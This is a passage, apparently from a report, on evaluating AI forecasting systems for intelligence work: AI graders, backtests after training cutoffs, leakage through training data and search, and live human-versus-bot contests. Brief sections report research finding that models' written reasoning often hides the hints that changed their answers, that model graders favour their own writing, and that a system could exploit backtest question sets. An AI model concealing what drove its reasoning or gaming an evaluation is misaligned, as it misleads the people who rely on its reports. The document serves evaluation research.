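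An agency could test whether better method goes with more accurate forecasts by grading papers on delivery and scoring their forecasts later. Suppose the true correlation between quality of method and accuracy is 0.4, and the agency can measure accuracy perfectly. Unreliable grades would make the correlation look smaller. If the reliability of a single grader is also 0.4, the observed correlation with one grader per paper would be about 0.25, and the agency would need about 120 papers for an 80 per cent chance of detecting it. With three graders per paper, it would need about 70. Brier scores are noisy in practice, so the agency would need more papers, but the project would still be modest for one that produces papers every day.

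### A template that a model can always fill in

A human analyst has to work hard to write a careful section on alternatives, so the section is some evidence that she considered them. An AI system can write one in seconds for any conclusion, including a wrong one, and it will fill in every cell of an ACH matrix if asked. A grader who marks the result against ICD 203 may therefore learn more about the system's writing than about its judgment. The false report about the Chinese ship had already shown that an official format proves little.

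The written steps may also have little to do with how the system reached its answer. In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints about the answer to test questions. When a hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 39 per cent. Much newer models have replaced both and may disclose such influences more often, but an evaluator should test this instead of assuming it.

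The analysts whose conclusions didn't match their matrices had the same fault, but it is easier to investigate in a machine. An evaluator can give a system the Northland evidence, record the probability of invasion it gives, then ask again in a fresh session with the informant removed. On the figures in the second table, the probability should rise from about 6 per cent to about 25. If it stays at 6, the informant's row in the matrix had no effect on the estimate. The evaluator can also shuffle the evidence or add an irrelevant item, neither of which should change the probability. Each test needs several runs.

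The evaluator can test whether a technique makes a system more accurate by running the tribes experiment on it with real questions. The system answers each question twice in separate sessions, once with instructions to use ACH and once without, and the evaluator compares the Brier scores. This requires as many independent questions as any comparison of two forecasters. A third set of answers, with instructions to start from the base rate, would show whether a simpler instruction works better, as the results for people suggest it might.

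AI could make devil's advocacy much easier, since a model can produce objections indefinitely and has no career to risk. But a model that argues against the agency's view on request is only playing a role, and role-played dissent has done badly in tests. It may be better to give the same evidence to several different models without revealing the agency's view, and see whether any reaches a different conclusion. That dissent would at least be real, though models with similar training may all make the same mistake.

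### AI as the grader

The CIA wants its AI tools to compare analysts' drafts with the tradecraft standards, which could let an agency grade every paper instead of a sample. Averaging ten grades from one model would make the result steadier, but it would not remove the model's own preferences. In 2024 Arjun Panickssery and colleagues found that language models tended to rate their own summaries above those written by other models and by people, and that this preference was stronger in models better at recognising their own writing. An agency should therefore not use the same model to write and grade papers.

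Before trusting an AI grader, the agency should compare its grades with the average grades that at least three trained people give the same papers. It can also take a sound paper and introduce one fault, such as describing a doubtful informant as reliable, replacing "likely" with "almost certain", or deleting the best alternative explanation. Each change should lower the grade on the standard it violates. Describing a doubtful informant as reliable is the hardest fault to catch, because a grader who sees only the finished paper can't know the informant is doubtful. Human and AI graders therefore both need access to the original reports to grade the use of sources.

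The evaluator should also test the opposite case by adding three pages of polished but empty discussion to a paper. If the grade rises, analysts will soon learn to pad their papers or have a model do it.

IARPA's REASON programme (Rapid Explanation, Analysis and Sourcing Online) gives AI a more limited job. It aims to produce software that reads an analyst's draft and suggests evidence she has missed or points out weaknesses in her argument. The analyst decides what to do with each comment. Steven Rieber, who managed both CREATE and REASON, had earlier worked in the office that grades papers against ICD 203.

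When the software only comments on a paper that a person writes, an evaluator can check its comments in a way that is impossible with a finished assessment. If a comment says the paper omits a report, the evaluator can look up whether that report exists and bears on the question. The agency could randomly give the comments to half of its analysts and compare the two groups' papers. Comparing only the grades would show whether the software helps analysts satisfy graders, so the agency should also score the forecasts and count how often a bad comment led an analyst to change a correct judgment.

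## Testing AI on events after its training cutoff

An evaluator normally has to wait months for events to happen before scoring the forecasts in an AI system's papers. A backtest removes the wait. For example, the evaluator can give a system whose training ended in April questions dated 1 July that events have since settled, and score the answers the same day. Testing the system on hundreds of geopolitical questions this way takes no longer than testing it on ten.

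A backtest also removes part of the policy feedback problem. No minister read the system's forecasts in July, so the forecasts can't have changed what happened. But governments did act on their own analysts' warnings that summer, so a system can still lose points for predicting an attack that one of those warnings prevented.

The weakness is that the answers already exist, and they can reach the system in several ways.

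### How to run one

The evaluator chooses a forecast date after the training cutoff of every system in the test, then writes questions using only what people knew on that date. Each system may search for news, but only in copies of sources as they stood on that date. It gives a probability for each question. The evaluator compares the system's Brier score with the score for always giving the base rate and with the scores of forecasts that people made on the same day.

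Wang, Wang and Deng (2026), in *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*, followed roughly this procedure for 1 July 2026. Their benchmark, FABench, has 287 yes-or-no questions on nine subjects, from central-bank decisions to geopolitics. Its frozen archive holds about 20 million English news pages that a crawler captured before that date, plus 684 Wikipedia articles as they stood just before it. Eight systems answered the questions without search, with the archive alone, and with the archive plus live web pages that another model had screened for later news.

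The researchers report their results on an index from 0 to 100. Converted back to Brier scores, where lower is better, five of the systems did as follows:

| System | No search | Archive only | Archive and screened web |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.209 | 0.180 | 0.173 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.214 | 0.183 | 0.176 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.202 | 0.189 | 0.181 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.236 | 0.190 | 0.183 |
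| Qwen3.6-35B | 0.247 | 0.245 | 0.233 |

The right answer was "yes" for 62 per cent of the questions, so always forecasting 62 per cent would have scored 0.236. Searching helped every system, and about four-fifths of the gain came from the archive, which cannot contain later news. On 54 questions that also had a price on the prediction market Polymarket, the best three systems did slightly better than the price just before the forecast date, but 54 questions are too few to show that they were really better.

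The result for geopolitics is much less encouraging. On average, searching helped little or made the forecasts worse, though there were only 15 such questions. Wang and colleagues suggest that the news before a geopolitical event is mostly commentary and competing predictions. Two systems, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6 Sol, declined some political questions, and the researchers scored them only on the ones they answered.

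### Cutoffs that are wrong or blurred

Developers publish a training cutoff to tell users when a model's knowledge may be out of date, but they don't guarantee that the training data contains nothing later. The date may cover only the main training run, and developers often train the model further on more recent material, such as users' feedback on answers.

Paleka and colleagues tested a version of GPT-4o with a stated cutoff of October 2023. Asked when President Biden met Xi Jinping in 2023, it replied that it had no information about a meeting. When the researchers told it that its cutoff was November 2023, it gave the correct date, 15 November. They don't claim this as proof, because newspapers were already discussing a November visit in October and the answer could have been a guess. Chat products can also leak information from after the cutoff through the standing instructions that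 a company adds after training. Those for Anthropic's Claude reportedly mentioned Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2025, although the model's cutoff was November 2024.

The only safe limit is the model's release date, since its weights normally don't change after that. Paleka and colleagues also suggest a looser rule, a gap of a few months after the stated cutoff. FABench follows neither rule. Of the eight systems that could search, only Qwen3.6-35B, the weakest, came out before 1 July. Claude Opus 5.5 has a stated cutoff of June 2026, and the makers of the open-weight models don't state one.

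Wang and colleagues argue that no system seems to have known the outcomes, because without search even the best scored only a little better than always forecasting 50 per cent. Their check would catch a model that had memorised most of the answers, but not necessarily one that had memorised a few. The best system without search also had the latest training cutoff, so it may have scored higher because it had seen some outcomes or just because it had read more recent news.

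### Telling a model to forget

Testing a new model on old events would be much easier if the model could ignore later information. Evaluators have tried instructing models to do this. In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave nine models 477 questions from Metaculus, a public forecasting site, and told them to use only what people knew before January 2023. Some of the questions resolved before every model's training cutoff, and the rest after all of the cutoffs. If the instruction worked, the models should have done equally well on both sets.

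The models did far better on the older questions. The instruction closed 48 per cent of the gap in Brier scores. It closed 91 per cent on business questions, but did worst on politics and geopolitics, the subjects an intelligence agency cares about, where it closed only 33 per cent. This is probably because the press covers wars and elections so heavily that a model learns their outcomes thoroughly.

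The older questions were about as hard as the newer ones for people on Metaculus, who scored 0.232 on the older set in the first two weeks and 0.243 on the newer set. The models averaged 0.11 on the older set and 0.24 on the newer set.

Reading the models' explanations would not have exposed the problem. Models trained to reason at length almost never mentioned later events, yet their gaps were larger than the others' (0.086 against 0.064). In one blatant case, Gemini 2.5 Flash predicted with certainty that a new country would join NATO in 2023 and cited the Turkish and Hungarian ratifications. A subtler model would have given the same answer, supported by a base rate and some plausible reasons.

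### Search results from after the event

A system with web access can find the outcome of an event even if it never learned it in training. Many evaluators have relied on Google and other search engines to filter out pages published after a given date. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, checked the pages that such searches returned for 393 Metaculus questions. For 71 per cent of the questions, at least one Google result contained major information from after the cutoff date, and for 41 per cent at least one revealed the answer. The figures for DuckDuckGo were 81 and 55 per cent.

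Their examples show why a date filter can't work. For a question from November 2021 about North Korean missile tests, Google returned a missile database first published in 2017 but updated through 2023. It also returned a 2016 article whose text was harmless but whose sidebar linked to news of a launch in December 2023. Another page was labeled as last updated in 2020 but mentioned Finland joining NATO in 2023. For a question about whether the United States and Iran would go to war by 2024, a CNN timeline running to 2025 revealed the answer because it listed no war.

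To measure the effect, the researchers took 93 questions for which the search had found the answer, and gave the pages to a model whose training ended before the events. The model scored 0.242 with only the clean pages, about the same as with no pages, and 0.108 with the leaking pages (lower is better). These 93 questions were the worst affected, so a typical set would show a smaller effect. The same model also judged which pages leaked, and it agreed exactly with human judges on 76 per cent of a sample.

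Filtering the pages with a second model helps a great deal. *Agentic Time Machine as an Infrastructure for Future-Event Forecasting* (Chai, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 61 past questions. The models scored 48 to 69 out of 100 with the open web and 23 to 35 with the filter. But this filter is given the right answer and removes any page that strongly implies it. It can remove an honest forecast that turned out to be correct, even though a person searching on the forecast date would have found it. In FABench the reviewing model is given only the page and the forecast date, so its decisions can't depend on the outcome.

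No filter removes every search result that reveals something from after the cutoff. *OracleProto* (2026), a framework for running such tests, includes an audit of 10,000 search results that had passed its filter, and 137 of them (1.37 per cent) still stated a fact from after the cutoff. At that rate, a system that reads twenty results for each question will meet at least one such fact on 24 per cent of the questions, if the leaks are independent. Many of these facts will have nothing to do with the question, so the share of spoiled answers is smaller, but nobody can say by how much without checking the leaked facts against the questions.

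### Frozen archives

Testers can avoid the filter by using an archive captured before the event. *FutureSim* (2026) describes a test that gives an agent news articles day by day and blocks its access to the web. In *Hindcast*, Ye, Dineen and colleagues (2026) let a model read only Reddit posts written before a chosen date, then score its forecast against both the outcome and Polymarket's price on that date. Bench to the Future 2 uses web pages collected on each question while it was still open.

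Even in an archive, the order of search results can leak information about later events. According to Wang and colleagues, Bench to the Future 2 ranks its pages using a live Google search, so a page that became important because of the event can rise to the top. Paleka and colleagues saw this effect when they searched Google for "wuhan" with results limited to dates before December 2018, and the city's Institute of Virology featured prominently. FABench instead ranks pages by a keyword formula that uses only the archive's own text.

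An archive also lacks any information that nobody collected for it. FABench contains only English-language news, which matters more for a dispute between two countries whose newspapers are in other languages than for American earnings reports.

An intelligence agency is better placed than academics to run these tests because its cables and reports carry the date they arrived, and nobody rewrites them after later events. The agency could give a system exactly what its analysts had on a given morning, provided the search tool leaves out later corrections and ranks the documents without using later ones.

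### Questions that only make sense afterwards

Suppose an evaluator in October 2026 collects old questions that events have settled, including whether Northland will invade Eastmark before 2030. That question can be in the collection only if the invasion has happened, because "no" cannot be confirmed until 2030. A system that infers it is being backtested can therefore answer "yes" without any information about Northland. Paleka and colleagues found this fault in at least 3.8 per cent of one earlier set of questions and at least 10 per cent of another. They recommend using a question only if the evaluator could by now have confirmed either answer.

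FABench seems to break this rule too. Some of its questions had deadlines up to six months after 1 July, yet events had settled every question by 17 September. When the question is whether something will happen by a certain date, an early answer is nearly always "yes".

Writing questions from news reports causes a related problem, because newspapers seldom report what didn't happen. One set included a question about whether somebody would find a body in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024. Nobody would have thought to ask that beforehand, so the question itself gives away the answer. Paleka and colleagues trained a small language model from 2021 on such questions without giving it any news. It picked the right answer out of four up to 80 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing.

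The choice of questions can also favour the archive. Wang and colleagues point out that Hindcast keeps only markets for which the Reddit posts strongly supported the side that later won. A system tested on these markets never faces a case where the public evidence pointed the wrong way, as it did in most famous intelligence failures.

A question's wording can reveal the answer even when its subject is fair. If a question asks whether Northland will send more than 11,400 troops to the border, such a specific number probably comes from a report of how many it sent. FABench sets such thresholds by applying a fixed rule to figures published before the forecast date, and it takes many of its events from calendars that predate the forecast. However, the models that wrote the 15 geopolitical questions searched the open web, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that some questions in the set were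 written with the outcomes visible.

An evaluator can test for all of these faults by giving the questions to a weak model that was trained before the events and has no access to news. If its forecasts are much more accurate than the base rate alone would give, the questions contain clues. A person who doesn't know the outcomes should also read the list and mark every question that no one would have asked at the time.

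### How a small leak produces a lead

Suppose two systems are equally skilled, and each would score 0.200 on 300 questions if neither had seen any outcomes. Fifteen of the events, 5 per cent, surprised nearly everyone. Each system would have given them a 30 per cent chance, and they all happened. Now suppose the second system's training included some news about those fifteen:

| How much the second system learned | Its forecast on the 15 events | Brier score on the 15 | Brier score on all 300 |
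|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30% | 0.49 | 0.200 |
| Enough to move it halfway to the truth | 65% | 0.12 | 0.182 |
| The outcomes | 100% | 0 | 0.176 |

The second system now appears to lead by 0.018 or 0.024 without being any better at forecasting. In FABench the gap between first and fifth place was 0.010, so a leak of this size could have moved the fifth-place system into first. A significance test would probably not detect the leak, because it only checks whether the lead could be due to chance.

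The middle row shows that half-remembered news does most of the damage. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, give the general formula:

improvement = b × w × (2 − w)

Here b is the Brier score the system would have earned without the leak, and w is how far the leak moves its forecast towards the truth, from 0 to 1. When w is 0.5, the system gets 75 per cent of the benefit of knowing the answer, and when w is 0.3 it gets 51 per cent. The formula assumes that leaked news always moves the forecast towards the correct answer.

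Leaked outcomes help a system most on events that surprised people, so the evaluator can sort the questions by how far the market price was from the outcome and see whether the system's lead comes mostly from the biggest surprises. If it does, the evaluator should check whether the system also gave high chances to unlikely events that didn't happen. A forecaster who hasn't seen the outcomes and often gives high chances to unlikely events will sometimes be wrong, whereas a system that has seen the outcomes will give high chances only to the unlikely events that happened.

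A second model can look for cruder signs of a leak. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) includes instructions for checking whether the reasoning behind very confident, correct forecasts describes later events in the past tense. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) proposes splitting a system's explanation into single claims and dating each one. Both methods can catch obvious leaks, but the experiment by Li, Wang and colleagues shows that an explanation without these signs is very weak evidence that nothing leaked.

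### Telling a leak from a well-informed model

Zhang and Stadie show that the usual check for leakage doesn't work. The check compares a system's scores on events before and after its cutoff. If the system does much better on the earlier ones, the evaluator suspects that their outcomes were in its training data. Zhang and Stadie scored five leading models on questions settled at least 30 days after each model's stated cutoff, so none of the outcomes should have been in the training data. Measured against the crowd's forecast, four of the five still did better on the earlier half of their questions, by as much as 0.061.

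The likely reason is that a model's knowledge becomes outdated. What it learned in April about a government's plans is still useful in May but is little help by December. This knowledge is legitimate, but it affects the scores in the same way as a leak. Zhang and Stadie prove that no amount of scoring can distinguish the two without outside information.

An evaluator who trusts a model's cutoff date can use it as outside information to check for leaked outcomes. The model's error should rise gradually as its knowledge goes stale, so a sudden jump at the cutoff suggests that it had memorised the outcomes of earlier events. A blurred cutoff makes the jump smaller, so a small jump doesn't prove that the leak was small.

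The other kind is a second model that finished training before any of the events, so its training data can't include their outcomes. Suppose the system under test scores 0.15 on questions from before its cutoff and 0.21 on those after it, while the older model scores 0.19 and 0.23 on the same two sets. The system's score changes by 0.06 and the older model's by 0.04. The evaluator attributes the 0.02 difference to leakage and corrects the system's score on the earlier questions from 0.15 to 0.17.

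This works only if aging knowledge would reduce both models' accuracy at the same rate. If the older model is so weak that it gives roughly 50 per cent for every question, its score will hardly change, and the evaluator will blame the whole 0.06 on leakage. An earlier model from the same supplier is probably the best choice.

Zhang and Stadie's method detected the leaks they had planted in models. Among leading models, it found one clear sign of leakage at a cutoff and no significant leakage in five whose scores would have looked suspicious under the usual check. This is fairly good news for backtests, though the method can miss a small leak.

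### Models trained only on old text

A more radical solution is to train a model only on text written up to a given year. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025) describes a model with one version trained only on text available up to 1999, so an evaluator could in principle test that version on the invasion of Iraq or the Arab Spring.

*DatedGPT* (2026) describes a family of models with yearly training cutoffs and a way to verify those cutoffs. The researchers measured how well each version predicted the words of texts from different years. For the version with a 2020 cutoff, errors began to rise steadily on texts from after that year. The supplier of a commercial model could run the same check, but outside evaluators usually can't, because they don't have access to the probabilities the model gives to each word.

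These models are small. The largest in *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* (2026) has 4 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, and comes close to ordinary models of similar size in language comprehension and common-sense reasoning. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, one of the systems in FABench, has 748 billion. A date-limited model's forecasts about Iraq would therefore be little evidence of how a leading system would have done. The 4-billion-parameter model was also designed with economic forecasting in mind, and nobody seems to have scored a date-limited model on a large set of geopolitical questions. Such a model may be more useful as the older model in the comparison above, if it isn't too weak.

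### The war with Iran as a test

The war in the Middle East began on 28 February 2026, after the training cutoffs of the models then available. Li, Li and Zhou (2026) used its first days as a test in *When AI Navigates the Fog of War*. They picked eleven moments between 27 February and 6 March and wrote 42 questions about what would follow. For each moment, they gave the models the news published before it, most recent first, and left out the oldest articles once the text reached about 480,000 characters. The pool of articles grew from 158 at the start to 1,787 at the end.

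The day before the first strikes, the models all rated the American build-up as serious but interpreted it differently. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Flash gave a lot of weight to reported progress in the Geneva talks and treated the troops mainly as leverage. Claude Sonnet 4.6's assessment was that a deployment of that size had created its own momentum and that Washington could no longer rely mainly on sanctions or diplomacy. That assessment turned out to be right, but one correct judgment about one war could easily be luck.

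The researchers judged the models more reliable on oil, shipping and logistics than on political signals between several governments. The models also tended to expect quick containment at first, and moved towards predicting a long war as the fighting went on. Abbot Smith's analysts in the 1950s were similarly slow to expect change, but evidence from one war is not enough to show that the models have a bias.

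Li, Li and Zhou say they did not intend the study as a benchmark, and it would have serious faults as one. Several questions are about whether something "could" happen, so the safest answer is always yes. The researchers gave each event at least a week to occur and counted it as not having happened if it hadn't occurred by the time they wrote. They chose the eleven moments partly by asking people in the region which ones they remembered most vividly. All eleven come from a crisis that became a war, so a system that always predicted escalation would have looked accurate. A fairer test would include crises that did not become wars.

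Later news may also have leaked into the test, which the researchers designed to exclude it. One answer they quote for 28 February discusses the appointment of Mojtaba Khamenei as Iran's supreme leader, which their own timeline dates to 3 March. The answer may belong to a later date, or later news may have entered through the articles, many of which came from news sites' own pages, which editors often update after publication.

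### What a backtest can support

A backtest is useful for comparing systems that answer the same questions with the same sources on the same date. Leakage can still distort the ranking, but many other faults, such as easy questions, affect every system to some degree. Chai and colleagues report that scores under their filter correlate strongly with scores on FutureX, a contest about future events, which is some evidence that backtest rankings also hold for future events.

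It can also reveal biases, which an evaluator can then correct or warn readers about. In FABench, the probabilities stated by Claude Opus 5.5 were off by about 11 percentage points on average and those stated by GPT-6 Astra by 6, although the two models were similarly accurate. Wang and colleagues also found that some systems relied on a precise rumour on social media over a newer official statement. Others applied a fact about one case to another, the same kind of error as the misread cargo on the Chinese ship.

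A few large events can still decide the score, since forecasts about the same crisis tend to be right or wrong together. FABench limits this by allowing at most two questions per conflict zone. The evaluator can also remove one crisis at a time and recalculate. Suppose one system leads another by an average of 0.02 over sixty questions, ten from each of six crises, and leads by 0.15 on one of those crises. Without that crisis, it trails by 0.006.

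Testing on a second forecast date is a stronger check. Wang and colleagues earlier ran 232 questions dated 1 March. On these, searching the archive slightly worsened DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's score, from 0.211 to 0.225, whereas in the July test searching helped a lot. The March systems could make fewer searches, which may explain the difference. Still, an agency that had seen only the July results would have been too confident about the value of searching.

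A good backtest cannot show that a system will cope with a new kind of crisis. The questions have to come from the months between the model's cutoff and the present, and Paleka and colleagues show that this period is getting shorter as developers release models sooner after training. In October 2026, a system with a June cutoff can be tested only on forecasts of up to about four months, about whatever happened that summer. If no war broke out in that period, the score is no evidence of how well the system would warn of one. Even if one did, the test covers only that war's warning signs, and the next war may start quite differently.

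## Forecasting events that have not happened yet

A live test needs no frozen archive or filter because the answers do not exist yet. For the same reason, the evaluator does not have to trust a supplier's stated training cutoff, and nobody can pick a question because of how it turned out. Policy feedback is still a problem, and a system may still copy somebody else's forecast.

The main drawback of testing on future events is the wait for results. Metaculus, the public forecasting site, opened its spring 2026 tournament for AI forecasters, or "bots", on 7 January, and the last questions resolved in May. *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) reported the results on 2 September. The best bots ran mostly on versions of GPT-5, whereas the backtest by Wang and colleagues already included GPT-6 Astra.

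Bot makers may also change their systems during a season, so a bot's final score can cover several versions. Metaculus keeps its own 65 bots fixed for the whole season, all with the same prompt but usually with different models. An agency that wants a score for one system has to freeze it in the same way, though the model may no longer be in use by the time the score is available.

### ForecastBench

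ForecastBench, the public test of AI forecasters, has two kinds of question. Dataset questions come from templates filled with figures on armed conflict, economic series, share prices and Wikipedia. Market questions come from prediction platforms, including Polymarket, Metaculus and the RAND site. According to *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026), which reuses the data, members of the public had seven days to answer, but AI systems get the questions only 24 hours before the deadline so that their makers have no time to steer the answers.

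The results appear on an index:

Brier Index = 100 × (1 − √Brier score)

Higher scores are better here, and a constant forecast of 50 per cent scores 50. The scores are also adjusted for question difficulty because systems answer different questions in different rounds.

On 6 July 2026 the median forecast of a group of superforecasters still ranked first on ForecastBench, with a score of 69.3 (a Brier score of roughly 0.094). The company Lightning Rod reported that its own entry was fourth, with 67.7 (roughly 0.104). Later that month the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the test, published *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The best system, from a company called Cassi AI, had a one-sided p-value of 0.41, meaning that if it and the superforecasters were equally accurate, it would fall at least this far behind by luck 41 per cent of the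 time. For entries from xAI and Google DeepMind the p-value was about 0.15, which makes a real gap more plausible.

The human side of this comparison is weak. The superforecasters made their forecasts in 2024, while the AI systems have kept answering new questions. In the published data, the superforecasters' score rests on 521 resolved dataset questions and only 57 resolved market questions, yet the overall index weights the two sets equally. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* argues that the contest ended two years ago. Good Judgment sells forecasts by superforecasters, so it has an interest in the answer, but the Forecasting Research Institute also says that its own extrapolation grows less reliable over time. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

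Early rankings have also shifted. ForecastBench publishes a preliminary table about ten days after a system enters, and the main table takes 50 days. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* reports that four Google DeepMind models ranked above the superforecasters on the preliminary table in March 2026, but only one still did in April. By July, 17 entries ranked above them. In a survey reported in Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, one respondent said that if enough systems enter every two weeks, one will eventually beat the human score by chance.

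As one reader objected, the comparison in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 update favours the humans because it sets a single model against the median of a crowd, which usually beats most of the crowd's members. For an agency, the fair comparison depends on whether the system would replace one analyst or a panel.

### Metaculus's Pros against the bots

Metaculus runs the best-designed live comparison of bots and human forecasters. In spring 2026, 173 bots answered 297 scored questions, each open for an hour and a half. Ten Pro Forecasters, whom Metaculus picks for their records, answered 99 of the same questions, chosen at random. The Pros had three days for each question and could discuss it among themselves, and Metaculus hid their forecasts from the bots. Metaculus then combined the forecasts of the ten bots that did best on the other 198 questions, usually by taking the median,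 and combined the Pros' forecasts the same way.

On each question, the bot team's score is:

100 × ln(bots' probability for the right answer / Pros' probability for the right answer)

Zero is a tie, and a score of −10 means that the bots gave the right answer about 10 per cent less probability than the Pros did. Where a question asks for a number, the formula compares how densely each team's forecast covers the true figure. The results so far are:

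| Season | Bot team's average score | 95% confidence interval | Probability on the right answer, compared with the Pros |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 | 11% less |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 | 9% less |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 | 16% less |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 | 18% less |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 | 1% less |
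| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −7 to 6 | 0.3% less |

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), published on 1 December, is the source for the summer result. Wilson reports a p-value of 0.935, and the interval in the table is derived from it. The Pros were ahead again, but the data are consistent with a modest lead for either side.

The spread of the spring scores implies a standard deviation of about 18 points per question. If the Pros really are 1.25 points better, Miller's formula gives about 1,650 shared questions for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. At 99 questions a season and three seasons a year, collecting that many would take more than five years.

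Individually, the Pros still look stronger. In spring, nine of the ten beat every bot, and in summer four did. Adding more bots to the team doesn't help. The ten best bots of the summer scored −0.26 as a team, and all 274 scored −12.08. An agency combining several AI systems should therefore test each one first and leave out the weak ones.

### The Metaculus Cup

The Metaculus Cup is open to both the public and bots. In spring 2026 two people took the top two places and a bot came third. On 5 September an AI system won the summer cup, the first to do so, and other AI systems came second and fifth. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that the cup had hundreds of entrants and that the winning bot's developer, Jeffrey Liang, spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it.

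The cup is a weaker test against the best humans than the Pro comparison, because anyone can enter. It is also short, with about fifty questions in the spring cup, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Human Superforecasters* (2025) cites a calculation that, in a contest of that length, a forecaster about 6.5 per cent worse than a perfect one would still finish ahead of it 24 per cent of the time. With hundreds of entrants, the winner is likely to be both good and lucky. When Liang won, his bot was also leading a separate contest for AI systems only, which makes pure luck less likely.

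Another live contest will open in early 2027, with about 35 questions that resolve by the end of that year. Astral Codex Ten's *Suggest Questions For The 2027 ACX/Metaculus Prediction Contest* says that AI systems can compete for the prizes and that Metaculus will publish its own AI forecasts on every question.

### Copying the crowd

*Foresight Arena* (2026) reports early ForecastBench results in which the best models scored about as well as the general public only when they could see the crowd's forecast on the market questions. Over all questions, the best models had a Brier score of about 0.122 with the crowd's forecast and 0.136 without it, compared with about 0.121 for the public.

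Averaging a system's forecasts with the market's, the test suggested earlier for systems that only match the market, also exposes copying. The result follows from an identity:

Brier score of the average = mean of the two Brier scores − (mean squared disagreement) / 4

Suppose the market scores 0.150. One system copies the price with small random errors of about 5 points, and another works independently and typically disagrees with the market by 25 points:

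| | Own Brier score | Score when averaged with the market |
|---|---|---|
| Copies the price | 0.1525 | 0.151 |
| Works independently | 0.170 | 0.144 |

The system that copies the market price ranks higher on a leaderboard, but only the independent system improves on that price. An agency that can already see the market should prefer the independent system.

*Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026), a preprint by the company Vaticinus Research that has not been peer-reviewed, applied a more elaborate test of this kind to 25 rounds of ForecastBench. It estimates that leading models add almost no information to a liquid market's price, and that larger models did no better. Superforecasters added at least ten times as much, though only one round of human forecasts was available.

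Trading profits suggest otherwise, since nobody can make money by repeating the market price. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, gained 6 per cent between June and September on $100,000 that its AI invested on the prediction market Kalshi. A developer at a rival, Preseen, turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months. The public seldom hears about the accounts that lost money, so these cases are weaker evidence than they appear. They may also be consistent with the preprint, which concerns the leading models themselves, while these companies add their own data and methods.

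Metaculus's bot tournament guards against copying better than the cup does. The Pros' forecasts stay hidden and each question closes after 90 minutes, so bots have little to copy on the site. A bot could still look up the price of the same event on a commercial market.

### Wars, share prices and numbers

None of these contests publishes a comparison with a human group on geopolitics alone. Metaculus sorts its questions into 17 categories, so the 99 questions it shared with the Pros average about six per category. An evaluator could learn almost nothing from a geopolitics score based on so few questions.

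The closest evidence comes from ForecastBench, which separates dataset questions from market questions. In May 2026, AI systems matched the superforecasters on dataset questions, which involve looking up figures and working out base rates, tasks that suit a machine. AI systems lagged on market questions, which more often concern single events with no data series behind them. In April 2026, according to Good Judgment, the superforecasters scored 80.3 on market questions and the best AI scored 75.8 (equivalent to Brier scores of about 0.039 and 0.059, where lower is better). In July, Cassi's system became the first named system to move ahead of the superforecasters.

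The Metaculus results show a similar pattern. In spring the bot team scored 3.47 on questions that asked for a number and −2.51 on the 63 yes-or-no questions. Metaculus warns that these samples are small. Still, both contests suggest that AI does better relative to people when there are figures to work from. Most questions about a foreign government's next move lack such figures. In the July backtest, too, searching the news helped least on geopolitics.

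The armed-conflict questions in ForecastBench are about how a count of recorded events will change, so a system can do well on them by extending a trend. An evaluator should not take skill at them as evidence that the system can foresee a war that hasn't started.

### How far ahead, and how rare

The live record covers forecasts of a few months at most. The cup runs for four months, and Metaculus's bot questions resolve within a season. Good Judgment complains that most of the resolved questions behind ForecastBench's preliminary table are those with the shortest horizons. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at the British company Mantic, thinks people still forecast better than AI over periods of years, but he told the Hindustan Times that good AI forecasters haven't existed long enough for anyone to test this rigorously.

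Performance on longer questions also depends on how a forecaster revises predictions. Li and colleagues' study of the Iran war cites work showing that models change their forecasts too little and inconsistently when new evidence arrives. A test with a 90-minute window and one forecast per question cannot detect this problem.

The contests provide very little evidence about rare events, and their rules may encourage the wrong habits. About two-thirds of the yes-or-no questions in the spring tournament resolved as "no". In its standard prompt, Metaculus tells its bots that good forecasters put extra weight on the status quo, because "the world changes slowly most of the time". That is good advice for winning a tournament, but it resembles the attitude Abbot Smith blamed for the worst estimates of the 1950s.

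Many bot makers also stop their bots from giving very low or very high probabilities, which makes sense under Metaculus's scoring rule. Moving a forecast from 3 per cent to 1 per cent gains about 2 points if the event doesn't happen and loses about 110 if it does. But a bot that never goes below 3 per cent gives the same probability to a one-in-a-thousand danger and a one-in-forty danger, and warning officers need to tell those apart.

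In *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Astral Codex Ten, November 2026), the blogger Scott Alexander writes that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026, they gave AI a 5 per cent chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous open questions in mathematics, by the end of the year. He suggests that starting from a base rate, which usually works, may fail in a field that changes this fast. If so, it could also fail in an unprecedented strategic crisis.

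### People with AI

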